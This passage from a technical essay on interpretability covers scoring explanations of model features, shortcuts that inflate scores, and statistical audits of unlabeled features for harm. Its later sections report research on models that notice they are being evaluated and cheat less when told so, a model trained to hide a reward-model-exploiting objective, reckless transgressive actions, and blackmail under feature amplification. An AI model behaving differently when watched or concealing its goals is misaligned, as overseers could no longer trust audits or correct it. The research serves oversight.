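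In their example of a faulty explanation that scores well, a neuron fires on "2000" but the explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the test passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of five random passages does is about 0.5 percent.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests which scoring methods can detect descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. The researchers started with labels marking which inputs contain a neuron's correct concept. To imitate a description that is too narrow, they deleted half of the positive labels at random. To imitate one that is too broad, they added positive labels at random until there were twice as many as before. A usable score should fall in both cases.

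Of the 18 scoring methods they tested, only five passed reliably, including ordinary correlation and F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54 percent of real neurons when the description was too broad. Correlation passed with randomly sampled inputs, but it failed when half the inputs were those that activated the neuron most strongly, as in Bills and colleagues' procedure.

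Balanced accuracy fails mainly because most features are rare. In the earlier example, a million passages include 200 polite refusals, and the feature fires on 100 of them. An observer who predicts that it fires on every polite refusal gets all 100 active passages right and makes only 100 mistakes on the 999,900 inactive ones, so balanced accuracy is 0.99995. F1 is only 0.67 because half of the predicted activations are wrong, giving a precision of 0.5 despite a recall of 1.

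Measuring F1 this way takes a very large random sample, because only one inactive passage in 10,000 reveals the mistake. A person can't judge that many passages, though a language model can, so a test for human observers is more practical if it includes near misses and reports the score on them separately. Oikarinen and colleagues also regard their tests as a minimum, so a scoring method that passes them may still be unreliable.

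### Earning a score without reading the description

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (December 2026), Chen examined the test items of four public systems to see whether a judge could score well while ignoring the explanation. One is Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features with their labels and scores. Its stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 Small typically use 20 passages that activate a feature and five that do not.

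Counting the marks is usually enough to find the correct answer. In an activating passage, the software marks only the tokens whose strength is at least 30 percent of the passage's maximum. In a non-activating passage, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in an activating passage on average, rounded up. Non-activating passages therefore have more marks on average (3.6 compared with 1.9). Chen's counting rule is to answer "no" if a passage has exactly the number of marks that the software gives non-activating passages, and "yes" otherwise. On 1,001 stored tests of 500 randomly chosen features, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

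The comparison is a little unfair, because Chen gave the rule the number of marks to look for. In a test Chen had specified in advance, a version that estimated this number from the unlabeled passages scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The comparison was inconclusive on a much smaller set of tests for Gemma-2-2B. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the scoring software. The reconstruction is probably right, since the software reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 tests.

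Chen found other shortcuts. Neuronpedia's passages for GPT-2 Small are 17 tokens long, and 91 percent of the activating ones peak on the middle token. Predicting a peak there and zero elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activation strengths. OpenAI's files for the GPT-2 XL neurons list the five strongest passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 for the rest scores 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions from the explanations scored 0.160 on the same 400 neurons. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it could not have used the shortcut.

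A judge does not necessarily use an available shortcut. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the stored judges, was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating passage if its middle token was unmarked. It may have used the position of the marks, or those passages may have been harder. Llama 3.1 70B, the other main judge, showed no clear sign of using either the position or the number of marks. Chen then gave the non-activating passages the same patterns of marks as the activating ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance, but Llama's changed by only 0.001. This test, unlike the original score, showed that Llama's score did not depend on the marks giving the answer away.

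Chen removed the position shortcut by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the peak could fall anywhere. Each of 49 features had about five activating windows and five random ones. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true strengths when it received the real explanation, and 0.013 when it received a shuffled one from another feature. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019.

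The shuffled explanation is a control. The windows and the judge stay the same, so the drop in the score shows how much the judge relied on the explanation's content.

Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if

score with the real explanation > best score of any rule that ignores explanations ≥ score with a shuffled explanation

Jev's result on the natural windows meets this standard, since 0.331 > 0.015 ≥ 0.013. The 0.015 is the score of the best fixed position, which Chen chose after seeing the data. The stored fuzzing scores fail because 0.838 is less than 0.969. The standard is only as strong as the list of rules, because a researcher can compare a score only with shortcuts someone has thought of.

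Chen also recommends cutting passages at random positions, marking active and inactive passages in the same way, and reporting how well the judge predicts differences between tokens within a passage. The last measure matters because a judge can get a moderate correlation just by knowing which passages are active.

These findings concern the level of the scores and do not show that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on Neuronpedia's passages and on the natural windows, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Llama's comparison of two dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B also barely changed when Chen removed the cues in the marks. But it is unclear whether Chen's test could have detected a distorted ranking. When Chen added a shortcut on purpose, it raised the scores but hardly changed the order of the features, so the test had almost no distortion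 to detect.

### Predicting what a change will do

Someone who predicts a feature's activations well may still be wrong about its role in the model. Huang and colleagues tested explanations of that role by patching, which replaces neurons' values on one prompt with their values on another. Suppose GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the values they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". An explanation's score is the share of prompt pairs for which the patched model gives the answer the explanation implies.

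They ran such tests for concepts including numbers, verbs and locations. On most tasks, patching the neurons that GPT-4's explanations picked out worked about as well as patching randomly chosen neurons. Numbers were an exception, but even there, the simpler method of ignoring the explanations and choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words in the test prompts worked far better.

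This is a serious failure for the explanations, though part of the problem may be the choice of neurons as the unit to explain. Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behavior. Individual SAE features can have clearer effects.

Observers can also predict a feature's effects without putting them into words. They could study pairs of continuations, one from the unmodified model and one from the model with the feature amplified, and then pick out the amplified one for a new prompt. Because they could pass this test just by noticing that a text looks odd, the researcher would amplify a different feature in half of the test pairs, by an amount that changes the model's output probabilities to the same degree. The observers would then also have to say which pairs involve the feature they studied.

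### Running a network on predicted activations

A more demanding test is to put the predictions into the network and see whether it still works. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this with Pythia 160M, a small language model. They replaced part of one layer with a transcoder that has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on each token. Llama 3 8B then read the text and each feature's one-sentence label, and predicted the feature's strength from 0 to 10. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions to roughly match the distribution of each feature's real strengths, then ran the rest of Pythia with the rescaled predictions in place of the real strengths.

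When the researchers used predicted activations for all the features, Pythia predicted text about as badly as when they replaced the transcoder's output with zeros. It performed only as well as a version of Pythia that had seen 10 to 15 percent of its training data. The transcoder caused part of this loss, because even with the true activations, Pythia performed only as well as a version that had seen about 25 percent of the data. The researchers got similar results with an SAE. In a later paper, Paulo and Belrose describe the results as "mostly negative".

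The main cause was false alarms. Suppose an observer correctly recognizes 99 percent of inactive features. On each token, 32,736 features are inactive, so the observer will wrongly activate about 327 of them, ten times the number that should be active. Llama's rate was only around 80 percent, which would mean more than 6,500 false alarms per token. Rescaling removed many false alarms but also many correct predictions.

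A stronger model with longer descriptions would probably do better than Llama 3 8B did with single sentences. Even then, a detection score that looks excellent for one feature can be far too low for running thousands of features at once.

For a single unlabeled feature, a researcher can run a smaller version of this test. They leave every other feature alone, replace this one's strength with an observer's predictions, and calculate

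share recovered = (loss without the feature − loss with predicted strengths) / (loss without the feature − loss with true strengths)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If the loss is 3.20 without the feature, 3.05 with the observer's predicted strengths and 3.00 with the true strengths, the observer has recovered 0.15 / 0.20, or 75 percent, of the feature's contribution. The test passages should include many on which the feature doesn't fire, because false alarms there can push this percentage below zero. The calculation makes sense only if removing the feature clearly raises the loss.

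### A protocol for a feature without words

None of these tests needs a verbal description. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, for instance, the human judges had only examples to go on. To test whether a description of an unlabeled feature works, a researcher can:

1. Set aside test inputs before anyone prepares the description. Some should resemble the texts behind the description. Others should differ from them, for example by coming from another kind of document or another language, and some should be near misses.
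2. Decide which of the three targets to test, how to score the answers and what score counts as passing.
3. Divide the observers into two groups at random. Train one on the feature's description and the other on a description of a different feature that the researcher has prepared in the same way.
4. Ask both groups for predictions about the same inputs.
5. Find the best score that a simple rule can reach on those inputs without the description, for example by counting marks or measuring the length of a passage.
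6. Report both groups' scores and the rule's score, with separate figures for familiar inputs, shifted inputs and near misses.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) lists three studies that tested people on the same items they had seen explained, so the participants could have succeeded by remembering the answers. The paper's own test of counterfactual simulation used randomly chosen changes to the input. Choosing changes at random is useful for testing descriptions of features too, because someone who has written a description may unconsciously choose changes that suit it.

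How observers are trained depends on the kind of description. If it is an example set, observers study marked passages and practice with immediate feedback, while a control group does the same with another feature's example set. If it is a coined word, the first observer is the model that learned the word, and the researcher can ask it whether a new passage is an instance. The control is a word trained for another feature. A person can take the same test after studying text that the model wrote in response to the word.

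A graph is most useful for predicting effects. Observers see which features influence the unlabeled one and which it influences, then predict what will happen on a new prompt when the researcher removes that feature. The "green" feature's links to hexadecimal color codes supported a correct prediction of this kind. The control group can receive the same graph with the neighboring features replaced by another feature's neighbors.

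The control group is especially important when observers learn from examples, because they may learn how the researcher built the items. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on Neuronpedia's passages. It scored 0.526 with the explanations, and the same kind of model scored 0.438 when trained without them. On natural windows, the version with explanations fell to 0.193. People could pick up similar habits, such as expecting the important word in the middle. A control group that studies similarly built examples would pick them up too, and the researcher could notice the problem from the group's high score.

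Suppose observers who studied the polite-refusal feature reach a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on familiar passages, compared with 0.55 for the control group and 0.56 for the best simple rule. On near misses, the observers score 0.60 and the control group scores 0.52. With 100 active and 100 inactive passages in each test, the gap on familiar passages is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap on near misses could easily be due to chance. The observers have learned what kind of passage to look for, but they may not know which refusals don't activate the feature. The researcher should add near misses to the training examples and test new observers on new passages.

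For a stricter test, the control group can study a closely related feature instead of a random one. If its members predict just as well, the description conveys only what the two features have in common.

### Why a passing score applies only to the inputs tested

A random sample can miss rare triggers, so someone who predicts the feature correctly on 300 randomly chosen passages could still have an error rate of up to about 1 percent. That limit applies only to passages chosen in the same way and to the version of the model that was tested. The error rate could be higher on legal contracts if all the test passages came from news articles, or on a later version of the model that has had more training.

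An observer can also pass with the wrong idea of the feature if that idea gives the right answers on the tested inputs. Lipton describes a model that learned to predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment. But if a hospital used the predictions to decide who needed treatment, asthma patients would get less of it and the pattern would no longer hold. An observer may similarly rely on something that accompanies the feature only in the test texts. Shifted inputs can expose this mistake only if some of them contain one without the other.

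## Deciding whether an unlabeled feature is harmless

An auditor who can predict what a feature does on new inputs may still not know whether it could help cause harm. They first need to decide what "harmless" means, because a feature can be harmless in one sense but not in another.

### What "harmless" could mean

By the simplest standard, a feature is harmless if it never fires in dangerous contexts, such as a request for malware. A feature that doesn't fire adds nothing to the activations, so it can't contribute to what the model does there. But many harmless features fail this test. A feature for closing brackets fires when the model writes malware because malware contains brackets, and a feature for polite refusals fires on dangerous requests because the model is refusing them.

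A better standard is that removing a harmless feature should never turn a dangerous output into a safe one. But removing the bracket feature might do this by breaking the malware. It would probably break ordinary programs just as often, so the auditor also needs to check whether the feature matters more to dangerous outputs than to similar safe ones.

The strictest standard also covers combinations of features. Let H(S) be the share of prompts on which the model produces a dangerous output after the auditor removes the set of features S. A feature contributes nothing to harm if

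H(S) ≤ H(S plus the feature), for every set S of other features

Suppose features A and B can each produce a dangerous answer on the same 10 percent of prompts, even without the other. The rate of dangerous answers stays at 10 percent if an auditor removes either feature alone, and falls to 0 if the auditor removes both. A therefore looks harmless when removed alone, but removing it after B eliminates the harm. To rule out such cases, the auditor would have to test each feature with every possible set of other features removed. In a dictionary of 1,000 features, each feature has 2⁹⁹⁹ such sets, which is more than 10³⁰⁰. Nobody can test them all, and researchers disagree about what to do instead.

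### Understanding every feature

Elhage and colleagues describe the most ambitious approach, called enumerative safety. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could make claims about all of them, such as that the model contains no circuit of a certain kind. The list would also help with dangers nobody had thought to test for. On this view, an unlabeled feature leaves a gap in the safety argument even if it has never caused alarming behavior.

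They expect capable models to have features for deception, so they suggest aiming for a subtler claim, for example, that none of these features take part in certain circuits.

The main objection to checking every feature for safety is that a complete list of features may not exist. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know how many features to look for when a model uses superposition. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that checking every feature relies on a strong claim, roughly that features account for everything a network represents. It argues that weaker versions of this claim are probably true but the strong version probably isn't.

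There is also evidence that dictionaries are incomplete. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) studies "dark matter", the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. SAEs of different sizes did badly on largely the same tokens, so a bigger dictionary may not solve the problem. Engels suspects that dark matter includes features that are active much of the time, which SAEs are poorly suited to represent. An auditor could therefore understand every feature in a dictionary and still miss part of what the model computes.

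### Bounding a feature's effects

An auditor may not need to know what a feature represents if they can show that its effect is too small to matter. This approach works for any feature, even one that nobody will ever be able to describe. If the bound on that effect comes from measurements, though, it applies only to inputs like the ones measured.

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and proved a lower bound on each model's accuracy. The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The shorter proofs use the models' mechanism: they attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Where this explanation leaves something out, the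 proof assumes the unexplained part takes whatever value would hurt accuracy most.

| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate calculations |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the mechanism | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| The model's division into three separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| More of the explanation of how the paths work | 70.2% | 2 million |

The models' true accuracy was 99.9 percent, so the bounds from the shorter proofs were quite loose. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this tradeoff between length and precision as a way to score explanations, because a more faithful explanation allows a shorter proof and a tighter bound. An auditor who wants a proof therefore still needs to understand the mechanism. Without that understanding, the auditor would have to run every input, and there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000.

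The possible effects of unexplained features also add up quickly in a proof. Suppose an auditor can prove that an unlabeled feature never raises the score of a dangerous token by more than 0.9 logits, and that the rest of the model always keeps this token at least 6 logits behind a refusal. Whatever the feature represents, it can't put the dangerous token ahead by itself. But seven such features could add 6.3 logits if they all raised the score together, and a proof has to allow for that. If each were equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the others, their combined effect would typically be only about 2.4 logits. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation as a key obstacle to their method, since the worst case can grow until the guarantee is useless even when the real errors are small.

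A proof also needs a formal definition of the outcome. Such a definition is easy to write for the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for harmful advice.

### Removing what nobody can explain

An auditor can also delete the unexplained features and use the model without them. If the model still works, the auditor no longer has to decide what those features were for.

The usual precedent is SHIFT, a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to guess people's professions from short biographies. In the training data, gender and profession always matched, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. A person then inspected the features that influenced the classifier and removed the ones that seemed irrelevant to profession, after which the classifier relied much less on gender. But this person had to recognize that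 a feature was about gender before removing it, so SHIFT doesn't show that it is safe to remove features nobody understands.

The main objection to deleting unlabeled features is that it would harm the model's abilities. Even replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, which discards only the part the SAE fails to capture (its "dark matter"), makes a language model worse at predicting text. Engels retrained the rest of the model around a fixed SAE and recovered 30 to 55 percent of the lost performance. Deleting unlabeled features as well would presumably lower performance again. Retraining also produces a different model, so the auditor would have to repeat earlier tests.

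Removing a feature can also make a model's behavior worse. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when representations of being tested were removed, a model could show malicious tendencies it had concealed. If one of those representations had been an unlabeled feature, someone might have deleted it as a precaution and made the model more dangerous. An auditor should therefore measure the effects of removing a feature before recommending it.

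### Flagging unusual activity

In mechanistic anomaly detection, an approach associated with the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, researchers record how a model's internals behave on inputs they trust, then flag later inputs on which the internals behave differently. They don't try to decide in advance whether a feature is harmless, and they don't need to name any of the features involved.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested a simple version on models trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentions Bob. The researchers attached a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to each layer. They collected the probes' outputs on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and calculated their average μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the outputs vary and how they vary together.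 The anomaly score for a new set of outputs x is

distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The same formula works for feature strengths. Suppose two unlabeled features usually rise and fall together on trusted inputs, with a correlation of 0.9, and the auditor has rescaled both to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The distance for a new input is about 2.1 if both features are at 2, but 8.9 if one is at 2 and the other at −2. The second combination is unusual even though neither value is especially unusual alone, so the detector can catch a change in how features vary together.

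Mechanistic anomaly detection has had mixed results so far. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors on such models. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They conclude that the method may suit low-stakes uses but probably needs better detectors and tests before it is used when the stakes are high.

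Even a good detector flags what is unusual, not necessarily what is harmful. If ten out of a million uses are harmful, a detector that catches all ten but also flags 1 percent of the harmless uses will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. It will also miss harm that was already present in the trusted examples, because that harm looks normal.

For a single unlabeled feature, it is usually most practical to start by measuring a bound. Anomaly detection can then flag inputs unlike those the auditor measured.

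### An invented audit

Feature 212 is a hypothetical feature of a language model that answers medical questions from the public. Labelers have failed to name it, and its example set has no obvious theme. An auditor wants to know how often it causes dangerous advice.

The auditor draws 3,000 contexts in which the feature fires, each from a different conversation. The auditor runs the model on each context with and without the feature, using the same random numbers to choose words both times. Physicians then grade the answers without knowing which ones were produced with the feature. A case counts against the feature if the advice is dangerous with the feature and safe without it. The physicians find no such case.

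If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no case in n independent contexts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With n = 3,000, the bound is about 0.1 percent, which still allows up to 1,000 cases of dangerous advice in a million uses in which the feature fires. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need to check about three million contexts and find no cases.

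The numbers get worse when the auditor has many features to test. If 1,000 features each had a true rate of exactly 0.1 percent, about 50 of them would still show no harm in 3,000 contexts. To keep the chance of even one such mistake below 5 percent, the auditor can allow each feature an error chance of 0.05/1,000:

n ≈ ln(1,000 / 0.05) / 0.001 ≈ 9,900 contexts per feature

That totals 9.9 million contexts, each needing two runs and two grades. For the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which has 34 million features, the same calculation gives about 20,300 contexts per feature, or roughly 690 billion in all. Human graders could not grade nearly that many, and even automated graders would be extremely expensive.

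The joint bound is also weaker than it seems, because it limits each feature's rate to 0.1 percent separately. If all 1,000 features fire on a prompt, those limits add up to 100 percent. To bring that sum down to 0.1 percent, the auditor would have to show that each feature's rate is below one in a million, which takes about 9.9 million contexts per feature.

### What breaks the calculation

The bound is an average over contexts, so it can hide a rare trigger. Suppose Feature 212 causes dangerous advice only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one of every 100,000 contexts where the feature fires. The audit will miss it 97 percent of the time. Ordinary users would rarely encounter the problem, but an attacker who knows the phrase could trigger it every time.

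An attacker might not need a special phrase. In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed. Because features overlap, an attacker can make many tiny changes that together disturb one important feature. The researchers are hesitant to say how much this explains attacks on real models, but the result is a reason not to treat a low average failure rate as protection against someone looking for a failure.

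The bound can also stop holding if people start using the model differently. Suppose 1 percent of the 3,000 contexts, or 30, concerned children's doses. For these alone, the upper bound is 9.5 percent. If a children's hospital later adopts the model and such questions rise to 20 percent of the model's uses, the overall rate could be as high as about 2 percent, 20 times the original bound, and still be consistent with the auditor's findings.

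The contexts must also be independent. If all 3,000 came from 100 long conversations, and the feature behaved the same way throughout each one, the audit would contain only about 100 separate observations and the bound would be 3 percent. If graders overlook half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles.

Testing features one at a time also misses their joint effects. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. For the 0.1 percent bound to hold for all pairs at once, the auditor would need to test about 16,100 contexts per pair, or eight billion in total. The auditor can instead choose which groups to test by how their features are linked or how often they fire together, but then the bound covers only those groups.

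Finally, the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December post by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving systems are weakening. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In 96 percent of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

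A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. But suppose, as a worst case, that the medical model suspects a test in 96 percent of the audit's contexts and gives careful answers whenever it does. Only 120 of the 3,000 contexts would then show how it behaves in ordinary use, and the upper bound would rise from 0.1 to 2.5 percent.

Some evidence suggests that suspicion of being tested changes a model's behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line to tell it that the environment was part of a benchmark. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. These results come from one environment and peralice calls them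 very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

Anthropic has also measured how often its models act on such suspicions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the scoring method from the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests. An investigator examines the model's internals, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 percent of transcripts, and Opus 5.5 on 36 percent. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. An auditor needs that estimate to know whether a bound is too optimistic.

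One response is to suppress the model's representations of being tested and run the audit again. Anthropic did this in experiments reported in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Such experiments rely on researchers having identified some representations of test awareness, so they would miss any that nobody has recognized.

### What auditors have done in practice

In the best-known practice audit, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model also learned to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the objective. They used SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to make the model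 reveal it.

Other researchers have since tested newer tools on the same kind of model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the 25 highest-ranked tokens at the start of the model's responses, even for a question like 17 times 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated auditors an activation verbalizer. These auditors were better at finding the root cause than auditors without it, and could find it without seeing the training data.

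Audits of real products have worked similarly. Before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used activation verbalizers to find reasoning about grading that the model had not written down. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods used in the system card's alignment assessment, lists SAE features such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive.

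These findings all depend on content that someone could put into words. The auditors were looking for signs of trouble, and a readable sign is enough to start an investigation. They did not need to show that the remaining features were harmless, and none of these results shows that an unlabeled feature is safe.

An auditor could choose which unlabeled features to test by looking for those that strongly affect a dangerous output or that changed a lot during training. Neither calculation needs a label. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, the Mythos Preview audit found causally important features using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would affect an output. The Sonnet 4.5 card compares the model's internals at different points in training.

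Links to other features can narrow the choice further, as they did for the "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic reports that Haiku generally recognizes the blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Amplifying the features led to blackmail, but removing them would probably have had no visible effect because the model already refused. An auditor should therefore amplify an unlabeled feature, within its natural range, as well as remove it.

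The researchers behind the Jacobian lens, which produces words, don't claim that monitoring what it reveals is sufficient. Automatic computations, such as tracking the length of a line, can bypass the contents that the lens reads, and the researchers caution that a misaligned behavior might do the same if training had reinforced it enough. Such a behavior could depend on features that have no words attached, so an auditor can't treat the absence of suspicious words as evidence that an unlabeled feature is safe.

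### Wording an auditor can defend

An audit report should claim only as much as its evidence supports. The claims in this table run from the weakest to the strongest.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "No effect found in these tests" | A record of the prompts, the changes made to the feature, the definition of harm and the method of grading |
| "Causes this harm in less than 0.1% of contexts like these, with 95% confidence" | No cases in 3,000 independent contexts drawn at random from a named source, or in about 9,900 per feature for 1,000 features, plus checks for missed harm and for test awareness |
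| "No contribution found alone or with these other features" | The same tests on named combinations of features |
| "Cannot cause this output on any of these inputs" | A proof that assumes the worst about everything unexplained |
| "Cleared" | Equally strong evidence for every input the model could receive, every combination of features and every relevant kind of harm, for the exact version in use |

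The compact proofs described here cover single-layer networks and a task with an exact answer. They fall far short of what an auditor would need to call a feature in a large language model "cleared". The auditor can move down the table to a stronger claim only by gathering more evidence, and a good description of the feature helps by suggesting which inputs and combinations to test.

A company may still decide to use a model with unlabeled features. That is a decision about how much risk to accept, and the report should present it separately from the findings. For Feature 212, the auditor could write: "In 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, we found no case in which this feature caused dangerous medical advice. If future conversations are similar and the model behaves as it did in our tests, the rate of such cases is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. We tested few questions about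 children and did not test combinations with other features."
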